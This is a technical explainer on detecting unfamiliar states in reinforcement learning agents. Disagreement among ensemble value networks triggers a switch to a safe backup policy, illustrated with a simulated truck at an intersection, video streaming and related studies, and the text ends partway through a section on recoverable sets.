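# Switching a Reinforcement Learning Agent to a Safe Backup Policy When Its Value Estimates Disagree

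## How the switch works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such agents can steer trucks or run a power grid in simulation. They tend to do well in situations that resemble their training but may fail in others, and their output doesn't show whether a situation is unfamiliar. One remedy is to train several neural networks on the same task, compare their value estimates before every action, and switch to a simpler, safer rule whenever the estimates differ too much.

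### A truck at an intersection

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) describes an early version of this switch. In its simulation, a 12-metre truck has to cross a road partly hidden by obstacles and give way to the cars on it. Once a second, the agent receives the state, which is the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every car it can observe within 200 metres. It then picks one of three actions: "stop" brakes for the stop line, "cruise" holds the present speed, and "go" heads for 15 metres per second. The designers assign a numerical reward to what happens next: 10 for crossing, −10 for a collision or for passing too close to another vehicle, and 0 for every other second.

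A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward, and the policy it finds is called the learned policy.

Since most actions earn nothing at once, the agent needs a measure of where an action leads. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

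$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r_k$ the reward $k$ seconds later and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which Hoel and colleagues set at 0.95. If "go" is certain to get the truck across in four seconds, its Q-value is 10 × 0.95⁴, or about 8.1. If "stop" means the truck gets across after twenty seconds, its Q-value is about 3.6. If "go" instead carries a one-in-ten chance of a collision at the four-second mark, its Q-value falls to 0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 8.1, or about 6.5, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value still goes.

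Positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list a Q-value for every state. Instead, a neural network takes the state as input and estimates three Q-values, one for each action.

### Why an unfamiliar state still produces an action

A network is a fixed formula that turns any input of the right form into three numbers, one of which is normally the highest. It has no fourth output for states that never came up in training. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020), an earlier study of highway driving, gives the example of an agent trained only on a one-way road that then meets oncoming traffic. The agent would output a decision as usual, without any warning.

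The numbers may also show no sign of uncertainty. Many networks, including those in the truck, consist of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its outputs change linearly with the input inside each one. Some regions extend without limit, so as an input moves far from the training data in one direction, the outputs eventually follow a single straight line. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a very mild condition, moving an input far enough in almost any direction drives the confidence of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, towards 100% for one category.

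The theorem does not apply directly to the truck, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound and the truck's inputs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, but the straight-line extrapolation still applies. Suppose the value estimate for "go" exceeds the one for "stop" by 1 when the crossing car is travelling at 15 metres per second, the fastest speed in training, and the gap grows by 0.5 for each additional metre per second. At 25 metres per second the gap is 6, although the agent has no experience at that speed to support it.

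Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes errors more harmful, because overestimated actions are the most likely to be chosen. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot planner that used a language model to propose skills. The model sometimes proposed impossible ones, such as picking up a table, and the planner selected some of them because their Q-values were wrongly high.

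Disagreement among several value networks can reveal that an input is unlike the training data, which a single network's estimate does not show. Each network starts from different random weights and learns from a somewhat different sample of experience. Their estimates converge where experience is plentiful and drift apart where it is scarce. In a robot-planning case, the variance among the networks was about ten times larger for impossible skills than for inputs from training, so the planner rejected any skill whose variance exceeded a threshold.

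### The rule in its two forms

With $K$ networks, each giving its own estimate $Q_k(s,a)$, the 2021 rule of Hoel and colleagues has three steps. Average the estimates for each action. Pick the action $a^*$ with the highest average. Then compute the variance of the estimates for that one action and compare it with the threshold $\sigma^2$:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} a^* & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a^*)] < \sigma^2 \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

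An agent might have five networks and a variance threshold of 1. (Hoel and colleagues mostly used ten networks, and 1 was among the variance thresholds they tried.) In a familiar state, the five estimates for "go" are 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2 and 7.8, with a mean of 8.0. The squared distances from the mean are 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0.04, which average to a variance of 0.02. This is far below the threshold, so the agent goes.

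In another state the estimates for "go" are 9, 2, 7, −3 and 5. The mean is 4, the squared distances from it are 25, 4, 9, 49 and 1, and the variance is 17.6, so the agent hands over to the backup policy. If waiting is still worth 3.6, "go" has the higher mean, and without the switch the truck would have pulled out based on an average of estimates that range from a smooth crossing to a crash.

Some software divides by four instead of five when it computes the variance of five numbers, which would give 0.025 and 22. The switching decisions in this example would stay the same, but whoever sets the threshold has to use the same convention as the running system. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so a threshold of 1 is meaningful only in relation to the rewards of 10 and −10.

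The 2020 rule from Hoel and colleagues computes a coefficient of variation for each action, which is the standard deviation of the action's value estimates divided by their mean. The truck rules out every action with a coefficient above 0.02 and takes the remaining action with the highest mean. If no action remains, it uses its fallback, which is to stay in its lane and brake hard.

On the numbers above, "go" passes in the familiar state (0.14 / 8.0, or 0.018) and fails in the other (4.2 / 4, or 1.05). The learned policy still stays in control if another action passes. For example, if the five networks put "stop" at 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, that action passes at 0.014, and the agent stops without using the fallback. In a similar case on the simulated highway, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, faster than any in training, while a slow vehicle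 blocked the truck's own lane. Changing lanes had the highest Q-values, but the estimates disagreed too much for it to pass. Gentle braking passed, so the truck braked, then changed lanes once the fast car had gone by.

The 2020 rule therefore interferes less, but it relies on a second choice in a state where the estimates for the first have just proved unreliable. It also divides the standard deviation by the mean, which can cause two problems that plain variance avoids. On the highway, nearly every second earned some reward, which tends to keep Q-values well above zero, but at the intersection they can be near zero or negative. A standard deviation of 0.14 around a mean of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.28, and the rule would exclude an action on which the networks very nearly agree. A negative mean makes the ratio negative, so the action passes any positive limit, however far apart the estimates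 are.

Recent systems mostly keep the 2021 form and change what they measure. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies it to a simulated power grid, where the backup is an optimiser that finds a feasible grid setting one step at a time. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) presents a switch for a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory. Its fifteen networks learned by imitating demonstrations and have no Q-values, so the switch measures the variance of their proposed movements. It hands over control only when that variance stays high for a while in more than two of the arm's seven action components.

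### Two kinds of uncertainty

Disagreement among the networks is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little experience. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment.

Epistemic uncertainty arose at the intersection when a car approached at 23 metres per second, because no car in training had driven faster than 15. The networks' estimates spread out, but enough training episodes with fast cars would have brought them back together. Aleatoric uncertainty arose in another test, when a car had slowed down behind one that was turning off. It would probably turn as well, but it might drive straight on. The agent had already seen plenty of cars do each, so further episodes would have made its estimate of the odds more exact without showing what this driver intended.

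A switch that relies only on disagreement responds to the fast car but can fail to respond to the slow one. In the earlier gamble, "go" succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a collision. The outcome is worth either 8.1 or −8.1, with a mean of 6.5 and a variance of about 24. Five well-trained networks would all estimate a Q-value near 6.5, so their disagreement would be close to zero. The switch would not activate, and the truck would take the gamble.

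Hoel and colleagues therefore had each network estimate the distribution of possible returns and added a second threshold for the variance of that distribution. Their combined agent keeps control only if the variance between networks and the variance between outcomes are both low enough. For the car that might turn, the variance between outcomes was 12.0, so any threshold below that would have kept the truck at the line.

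Zhang also computes both quantities but lets only epistemic uncertainty trigger the backup. He measures it as the average squared distance between each network's distribution of returns and the average distribution, so networks that agree on the mean return but differ on how much returns can vary still count as disagreeing. Papers define these terms differently. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the spread among networks, but ties aleatoric uncertainty to the variety of behaviour in a fixed set of recorded data. High aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a reason to give the learned policy more freedom in that paper, but a reason to stop at the intersection.

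### False alarms and missed detections

Switching to the backup policy is correct when the backup policy is expected to earn more reward than the learned policy. Let $V_L(s)$ be the expected total discounted reward from state $s$ if the learned policy keeps control, and let $V_B(s)$ be the expected total if the backup policy takes over. A false alarm is a switch to the backup policy in a state where $V_L(s) \ge V_B(s)$. A missed detection is a state where the learned policy keeps control although $V_B(s) > V_L(s)$.

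If the road is clear and "go" would succeed, the learned policy is worth 8.1 and waiting is worth 3.6, so a false alarm loses about 4.5. If "go" would end in a collision four seconds later, the learned policy is worth −8.1, so a missed detection loses about 11.7 compared with waiting. On the road only one of the two policies runs, so nobody observes both values. In a simulator, one can decide how long the backup policy keeps control after a switch, then run each policy many times from the same state and average the results.

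Zhang uses a similar comparison to find the states in which the agent should switch. A state is critical if the learned policy earns less long-run reward than a reference policy, or incurs more long-run cost from breaking operating limits, by more than a set margin. The reference is an optimal policy rather than the backup, so a state can be critical even where the backup would do worse than the learned policy and switching would lose reward.

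Much of the literature is instead about whether the state is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in training. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, showed with image classifiers that this can differ greatly from whether the model is wrong. One of their networks labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after they brightened the images by a factor of two. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images, if it counted the brightened ones as unfamiliar, would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. It would also accept every mistake on the ordinary images, roughly one image in sixteen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same view and adds that training sets often contain examples that the trained model gets wrong.

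*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a new set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's average cost there is higher than in training. For example, if a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, new paint on the walls should not set off its detector, but a denser field of obstacles should. This definition is closer to what a switch needs, but the method judges a whole set of environments after a handful of trials, whereas the truck needs a decision every second. It also compares the learned policy with its own past performance rather than with the backup.

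Disagreement between the networks is meant to detect unfamiliar situations, which are not always the dangerous ones. A car that leaves the intersection at 23 metres per second is unfamiliar but harmless, and if the networks disagree about it, the truck waits unnecessarily. The hidden stretch of road is dangerous even though it is familiar. An agent without a switch still collided in about one in ten test episodes in the same kind of light traffic it had trained on. A truck that is already halfway across when a fast car appears may be in an unfamiliar and dangerous state that its learned policy handles badly. A backup policy that always brakes would stop it in the car's path, so Hoel and colleagues had theirs brake only while the truck could still stop before the intersection. If driving on would have done better than braking, switching to an always-brake policy at that point is a false alarm.

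## Building an ensemble whose disagreement signals unfamiliar states

The switch works only if the networks agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where data are missing. Ten identical networks trained on identical data would agree everywhere, even in states absent from that data. Training therefore has to keep the networks different enough to disagree in unfamiliar states while still agreeing in ordinary traffic.

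### Training the networks side by side

Most of the method comes from research on exploration, which asks what an agent should try while it is still learning. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, extended the deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard way to train one network to estimate Q-values. A DQN learns from single steps. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and reached state $s'$. The program then moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

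$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If "cruise" earns no reward this second and the best action in the next state has an estimated Q-value of 8.0, the target is 0.95 × 8.0, or 7.6. Because the target contains an estimate, errors and disagreement in later states spread back to earlier ones. To keep the target steady, the program computes it with an older copy of the network, which Hoel and colleagues updated every 20,000 training steps.

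They trained the truck's ten networks as follows:

1. Give each network its own random starting weights and its own replay buffer, a store of past steps.
2. At the start of each episode, which is one attempt at the intersection, pick one network at random and let it choose every action until the episode ends.
3. After every step, offer the record of that step to each buffer. Each buffer keeps it with probability 0.5, independently of the others.
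4. Update each network on 32 records from its own buffer, with a target from its own older copy.
5. Continue for three million steps.

The random buffers imitate bootstrapping, a statistical method that recomputes a result on random samples of the data to see how much it varies. If fast cars appear in only three recorded steps, each network has a one-in-eight chance of training on none of them, so the estimates are likely to differ. If they appear in 100,000 steps, each buffer receives about 50,000 of those steps, and the estimates should be close.

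The 2016 version saved computation by putting $K$ outputs on one network. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes how each record had a list of zeros and ones that determined which outputs could learn from it. In the original experiments, the probability that an output would learn from a given record made no difference to game scores, but that result does not cover the detection of unfamiliar states.

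Letting one network act for a whole episode also makes disagreement a better signal for when to switch. A network that overestimates an action's value keeps choosing that action, so the agent collects the data that correct the mistake. After training, the networks should then disagree mostly about states the agent did not encounter in training.

### Adding a fixed random network to each member

Bootstrapping can only create variety from differences in the data. If an agent has never received a reward, every sample of its experience contains nothing but zeros, and all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this example and propose a remedy, which Hoel and colleagues adopted for the truck. Each member of the ensemble becomes the sum of two networks:

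$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Training changes $f_k$. The other network, $p_k$, has the same structure but keeps its random starting weights throughout training. It is called a prior because its contribution to the estimate is not learned from the data. The number $\beta$ sets how large that contribution is.

Suppose the correct Q-value in a familiar state is 8, and the scaled priors of two members are 3 and −6. Training brings $f_1$ to 5 and $f_2$ to 14, so both sums equal 8 and the members agree. Now a car approaches at a speed not seen in training, and the priors become 7 and −9. Training has not adjusted $f_1$ and $f_2$ to cancel these new values. If they still output 5 and 14, the sums are 12 and 5, with a variance of 12.25. In a real network, $f_k$ also changes with the input, and close to the training data it may still cancel most of the prior. The cancellation becomes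 less reliable as states become less familiar.

For linear models with normally distributed noise, a version of this procedure makes each trained member a random draw from the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over models implied by the prior and the data. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, so the evidence for using priors with them is experimental.

The main experiment in the 2018 paper used an $N$ by $N$ grid. The agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right reduces its total reward by 0.01/$N$, and only an agent that goes right every time receives the reward of 1. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find that reward. With ensembles of 20, Osband and colleagues compared bootstrapping alone, bootstrapping with a penalty that pulled the weights towards their starting values, and bootstrapping with added priors.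 Only the ensemble with added priors succeeded on the large grids, which went up to $N = 60$. It was also the only method to get a positive score on a task that involved swinging a pole upright on a cart.

An agent that explores this way depends on its networks continuing to disagree about states it has not visited, so these results are evidence that priors preserve disagreement. They do not show how well that disagreement identifies unfamiliar states after training. Work on priors for this kind of ensemble continues in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), which places the prior on the data-generating process.

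### How strong the priors and how many networks

Hoel and colleagues varied $\beta$ and $K$ at the intersection. They first tested the agents without the switch, in 1,000 episodes of dense traffic like that used in training, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Prior scale $\beta$ | Networks $K$ | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 29.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 32.1 |
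| 300 | 10 | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 44.6 |
| 300 | 3 | 3.0 | 34.8 |
| 300 | 30 | 1.9 | 34.6 |

A single DQN collided in 4.0% of episodes and took 31.7 seconds to cross. The ensemble without priors crossed fastest and collided less often than the single network. These results don't justify dropping the priors, however, because good driving in familiar traffic is little evidence that the ensemble's disagreement is useful.

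In the detection test, the truck started close to the intersection, with a clear view and a speed of 7 metres per second. Hoel and colleagues then raised the top speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 to 25 metres per second. Without a switch to the backup policy, collisions increased significantly. With a strict enough threshold for disagreement, they fell almost to zero, although more episodes ran out of time while the truck waited.

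The comparison of ensembles used a threshold standard deviation of 2, or a variance of 4. When $\beta$ was too small, the estimates stayed close together even for fast cars, which made these unfamiliar states hard to detect. When $\beta$ is too large, the trainable networks cannot easily cancel the priors, and disagreement can persist in familiar states. The rise in crossing time from 29.4 to 44.6 seconds may reflect this, though $\beta$ also changes how the agent explores.

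The right $\beta$ depends on the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the Q-values ten times larger, so $\beta$ must also be ten times larger to stay in proportion. The value of 300 came from an informal search and suited this particular network with rewards of 10 and −10. One check is to track the disagreement on familiar test episodes during training. In the truck example, it shrank as training went on. If it does not shrink, the priors may be too strong or the training too short.

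More networks made the uncertainty estimate more accurate. If the members' estimates are roughly normally distributed, the typical relative error of their variance (computed with division by $K-1$, where $K$ is the number of networks) is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. That is 100% for three networks, 47% for ten and 26% for thirty. Three are too few because an error that large can easily make a state appear much more or much less familiar than it is.

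Training an ensemble takes more computation than training a single network. On a standard desktop computer, the single DQN trained in 12 hours and the ensemble with priors in 72. A single network that estimates the whole distribution of returns took 24 hours, and an ensemble of such networks took 96. Hoel and colleagues had not optimized the code for speed, but they ran parts of the training in parallel, so ten networks took only six times as long as one.

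### Why each network needs its own target

In step 4 above, each network learns from a target it computed itself. Many reinforcement learning methods instead give all their networks one shared target, often the lowest estimate, to counteract the tendency to overrate actions. Sharing a target has a serious drawback when disagreement between the networks triggers the switch to the backup policy.

In the unfamiliar state, the five estimates for the best action were 9, 2, 7, −3 and 5, with a variance of 17.6. Suppose another state always leads to this one a second later, with no reward. If each network uses its own target, the five estimates for the earlier state become 8.55, 1.9, 6.65, −2.85 and 4.75. Their variance is 15.9, so the agent switches to the backup policy one second before it would reach the unfamiliar state. If all five networks learn from the average, each estimate becomes 0.95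 × 4, or 3.8, and the variance is zero.

The five networks still learn the same value if they share a pessimistic target. When that target is the mean minus the standard deviation, they all learn −0.19. This makes the agent more cautious about that state, but it won't trigger a switch that depends only on the variance. In practice, different starting weights and samples leave some disagreement, but it no longer reflects uncertainty about later rewards. Osband and colleagues used a similar two-state example in 2018 to show how standard training can discard this uncertainty.

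Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a further problem with shared targets. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Such agents often rate an action by the ensemble's mean minus a penalty for disagreement. For very wide networks, the penalties after long training are approximately:

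$$\text{own targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_k\left[(B\,d_k)^2\right]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared target: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_k\left[d_k^2\right]}$$

Here $d_k$ lists, for each recorded step, what remains of network $k$'s random starting function at the next state after fitting the data once. The matrix $B$ carries these values back along the recorded steps. When each network has its own target, the square root comes last, so the penalty cannot be negative. With a shared target, the multiplication by $B$ comes last, and $B$ can have negative entries. If one of its rows is (1, −0.8) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the penalty is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which gives the agent a bonus for an action it should distrust.

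Ghasemipour and colleagues checked this with simple linear models on randomly generated data. They ran 1,000 simulations, discarded those in which learning could diverge, and found such a bonus in 221 of the rest. In harder tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through mazes after learning from recordings of aimless runs. Ensembles with shared pessimistic targets failed completely, with either 4 or 64 networks. Ensembles in which each network had its own targets beat the best earlier results, though the two programs differed by just two lines of code. These scores measure the quality of the learned policy, so they are only indirect evidence for using separate targets in a switch.

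Even with separate targets, an ensemble may disagree relatively little about actions missing from the data. Beeson and Montana (2023), in *Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning*, found this when the policy was free to choose such actions during training. Each target includes the estimated value of the policy's next action, so training repeatedly uses that estimate even if the action is not in the recordings. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions increased disagreement about unrecorded ones, with either shared or separate targets. Ten networks were then enough, whereas an earlier method had needed up to 500 on some tasks. Beeson and Montana used shared targets for the easier tasks and separate targets for the harder ones.

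Shared targets remain in use. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation across networks from the training target. At its best setting, this raised average returns by 18.5% and 18.8% over two standard algorithms on simulated movement tasks. The paper describes the networks as independently trained, but its algorithm moves them all towards the same target. Such an ensemble may produce a better policy and still be a poor trigger for the backup policy, so anyone adding a switch to an existing agent should check how its targets were computed.

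### How large the disagreement should be

Separate targets let disagreement travel back from later states, but they do not ensure that it has the right size. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) derived the right size, called the epistemic variance, in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. It is the variance of the policy's expected return across all the environments that could have produced the agent's data, with each environment weighted by its probability.

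Luis and colleagues showed that this variance, $U(s)$, obeys an uncertainty Bellman equation:

$$U(s) = \gamma^2 \left( u(s) + \sum_{a,s'} \pi(a\mid s)\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s') \right)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$, and $\bar p$ is the chance of reaching $s'$, averaged over the possible environments. The sum is therefore the average variance of the next state. The term $u(s)$ corrects for uncertainty at the current step. The proof assumes that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode and that learning about one state-action pair gives it no information about the others.

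In the earlier example, one state always led to another whose value had a variance of 17.6, so $u(s)$ is zero and the equation gives 0.95² × 17.6, or 15.9. This is the variance that separate targets produced, which was lost when the ensemble shared a target.

The correction $u(s)$ is needed because transitions are random. Suppose the truck has a known probability of one half of reaching the uncertain state, and otherwise reaches a state that is certainly worth 4, which is also the mean value of the uncertain state. Each network's deviation from the mean is then halved, so the variance falls to a quarter of 17.6, or 4.4 before discounting. Averaging the variances of the two next states gives 8.8, twice the correct value, so $u(s)$ must be −4.4. An older form of the equation lacks this correction and gives only an upper bound on the variance. In a small example from Luis and colleagues, the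 bound was 21.3 and the true variance was 15.7.

The variance between networks in a real ensemble can be too high or too low. When Luis and colleagues used ensembles to guide exploration in a maze of seven rooms, the plain variance between networks was larger than the equation's answer, and the agent needed more episodes to learn. On a pendulum task with rare rewards, the networks' predictions varied too little to sustain exploration reliably. Adding a network trained to carry the variance back from later states kept the agent exploring. The same variance can therefore reflect different amounts of ignorance in different ensembles, so the threshold for switching to the backup policy has to be set from data.

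### Choosing a measure of disagreement

Variance averages squared differences, so it grows a hundredfold when every reward grows tenfold. The standard deviation grows only tenfold and is easier to read because it has the same units as the reward. Either can control the switch, since a variance threshold of 4 and a standard deviation threshold of 2 trigger it in exactly the same states.

The coefficient of variation doesn't depend on the units of reward, because changing them multiplies the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor. But it fails when the mean is near zero, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to the reward for every second adds 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, to every Q-value. The best policy and the differences between networks stay the same, but the coefficient for the unfamiliar state drops from 1.05 to 0.17, so a threshold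 that caught the state before may now miss it.

Another way to make a variance threshold independent of the reward units is to divide all Q-values by their average absolute value in the data before computing the variance. Beeson and Montana use the same division to balance two terms during training. Because every state has the same divisor, a mean near zero in one state would not inflate that state's variance, but adding a constant to the rewards would still change the result.

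These measures compare only the networks' averages. Suppose one network predicts a certain return of 4, while another predicts −4 or 12 with equal probability. Both have a Q-value of 4, so the variance between them is zero, although they disagree about whether the action is a gamble. The Wasserstein distance captures the difference:

$$W_1(F,G) = \int_0^1 \left| F^{-1}(\tau) - G^{-1}(\tau) \right| d\tau$$

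$F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the return below which a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes fall under the distribution $F$, and $G^{-1}(\tau)$ is the same for $G$. In practice, one sorts an equal number of predicted returns from each network, pairs them by rank and averages the gaps. Here the gap is 8 in both the lower and upper halves, so the distance is 8.

| Measure | Value in the example | All rewards × 10 | 20 added to every return |
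|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 17.6 | 1,760 | 17.6 |
| Standard deviation | 4.2 | 42 | 4.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Wasserstein distance | 8 | 80 | 8 |

The Wasserstein distance requires networks that predict whole distributions, such as the ensemble that took 96 hours to train. It is useful for detecting when the networks disagree about risk, but it can cause false alarms because they may differ over rare outcomes that do not affect which action is best. For ordinary Q-networks, variance or standard deviation is the simplest choice, provided the designer adjusts the threshold whenever the rewards change.

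### Disagreement about values, about actions, or a test of the input

A switch could also compare the actions that several agents recommend, rather than their value estimates, or test whether the input resembles the training data. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared both approaches with value disagreement in an early study of video streaming.

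A streaming player downloads a video in short chunks and has to choose a quality level for each. High quality looks better, but if the connection slows down, playback stops while the player waits for data. The learned policy was Pensieve, a reinforcement learning agent for this task. The backup policy was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that picks the quality according to how much video the player has already stored. Each chunk $i$ added one term to the score:

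$$\text{score} = \sum_i \left( b_i - \mu w_i - \left| b_i - b_{i-1} \right| \right)$$

Here $b_i$ is the bitrate of the chunk, $w_i$ is the time the viewer waited for it, and $\mu$ sets how heavily waiting is penalised. The last term penalises jumps in quality between chunks, so it starts with the second chunk. The test video had 48 chunks of about four seconds, at six quality levels, and played five times in a row.

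Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network speeds. Two were recordings from mobile networks, one 3G in Norway and one 4G in Belgium. The other four were random samples from two gamma distributions, a logistic distribution and an exponential distribution. They trained on each set and tested on all six, which gave six pairs with the same training and test set and 30 with different ones.

The three triggers worked as follows:

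- **Novelty detection.** Every step, the program computed the mean and standard deviation of the last ten network speeds. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data, received the latest 5 of these pairs for the real recordings or the latest 30 for the random data. The player switched after three results in a row outside the boundary.
- **Policy disagreement.** Five agents trained from different starting weights. Each gave a probability for every quality level, and the program measured how far these probabilities lay from their average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
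- **Value disagreement.** Five networks, also with different starting weights, estimated the future reward of a single agent's policy. The program measured how far each estimate lay from the average.

For both ensembles, the program dropped the two members furthest from the average and added up the distances of the other three. It switched to the backup policy when the variance of that sum over the last five steps stayed above a threshold for a set number of steps.

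A trigger that rarely fires does well on matched data and badly on mismatched data, which makes a direct comparison unfair. Rotman and colleagues therefore adjusted the two ensemble thresholds until all three triggers gave the same score on matched data. That score was between the scores of Pensieve and Buffer-Based, so the protection reduced performance somewhat in familiar conditions.

On mismatched data, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. To compare the 30 pairs, Rotman and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random choice was 0 and Buffer-Based was 1. All three triggers improved on Pensieve's minimum, mean and median. Novelty detection had the best minimum and mean, and value disagreement had the highest maximum. Policy disagreement had a marginally better median than the others but a much lower minimum. It did well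 on most pairs but failed so badly on some that its mean was below zero, which is worse than random choice.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned different policies that were all good. If two quality levels are almost equally good in some state, one agent may give the higher level a probability of 99% and another may give the lower level 99%. Each agent's distribution then has a divergence of 0.64 from their average, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two agents, although either choice would be fine. Such disagreement appears even on familiar data. The policy ensemble therefore needed a more tolerant threshold to match the other triggers' score on that data, and it then missed cases in which Pensieve was failing. The value networks did not have this problem because they all estimated the value of the same policy.

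The same objection applies less strongly to the chemistry robot of Jones and colleagues, which also compares proposed actions. Its networks are trained to imitate the same set of demonstrations, so they are less likely to learn different solutions. The problem could still occur if the demonstrations show two ways to do a task.

The truck's ensemble falls between the two designs. Each network estimates the value of taking an action and then following its own greedy policy, so the networks do not all evaluate the same policy. Two equally good plans still have similar Q-values, so this difference should cause little disagreement in familiar states.

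The study is weaker evidence on whether novelty detection is better than value disagreement. It covers one application and one backup policy, and its value networks had neither random priors nor separate samples of the data. Its ensemble triggers also responded to the variance of the disagreement over five steps, so the player did not switch when disagreement was high but steady. A trigger that uses the disagreement itself, like the truck's, might have ranked differently.

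Novelty alone can also be misleading. Osband and colleagues used a simple linear problem in 2018 to show that an input's rarity need not match the uncertainty of its value. In streaming, the novelty detector switched whenever network speeds looked unusual, even if Pensieve could handle them. This made the detector the safer choice and may explain why value disagreement reached the higher maximum.

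### Cheaper alternatives to separate networks

The novelty detector trained in under eight seconds, while each streaming agent took about eight hours and each value network about four. At run time, novelty detection took 0.5 milliseconds per decision, policy disagreement took 3 and value disagreement took 4. These run-time differences mattered little because the player made a decision only every few seconds.

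The extra computation an ensemble needs matters more when the networks are larger. In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, 64 separate networks trained at 11% of the speed of one, while a single network with 64 outputs trained at 88%. But in the maze tasks, this design and two other ways of sharing weights between members failed at most settings, whereas separate networks succeeded. Shared layers have worked elsewhere. Osband and colleagues used them in 2018 to save computation on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent still explored successfully once they had added priors.

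Dropout needs only one network. It switches off random units, so repeated passes over the same input give different answers, and the spread of those answers is the measure of uncertainty. Osband and colleagues proved that duplicating the entire training set, even a thousand times, does not change this spread, but a measure of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the agent gathers more data.

Random network distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on the training data, and uses its error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, as the signal. Beeson and Montana describe a method from 2023 that used it to tell recorded actions from unrecorded ones well enough to learn competitive policies. That method needed only two value networks, but the extra training made it take more computation than their own ensemble of ten. The error measures how unusual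 an input is, not how uncertain its value is, so as with novelty detection, the signal can be high in states that the learned policy handles well. Evidential networks, such as the safety critic in a method called SEVI, instead output both an estimate and a measure of the evidence behind it.

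## Choosing a backup policy and checking that it is safe

Reliably detecting unfamiliar states helps only if the backup policy can still prevent harm. Braking, for example, is safe when a truck is 100 metres from an intersection but dangerous when it is in the middle of one. A designer therefore has to know in which states a backup policy works, as well as what it does.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set of a backup policy contains every state from which that policy, if it takes control now and keeps it, avoids harm from then on. If $H$ is the set of harmful states, such as collisions, and $s_t$ is the state $t$ steps after the handover, the recoverable set is:

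$$R = \{\, s_0 : s_t \notin H \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ when } \pi_{\text{backup}} \text{ is in control} \,\}$$

Where chance plays a part, the designer can instead require a high probability of avoiding harm, such as 99.9%.

For the truck, the braking distance determines the recoverable set. A vehicle that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant rate $b$ stops after $v^2/2b$ metres. Hoel and colleagues limited braking to 3 metres per second squared, so the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second and 8.2 metres from 7. If crossing traffic is the only danger, the truck is in this set as long as the stop line is at least the braking distance away.

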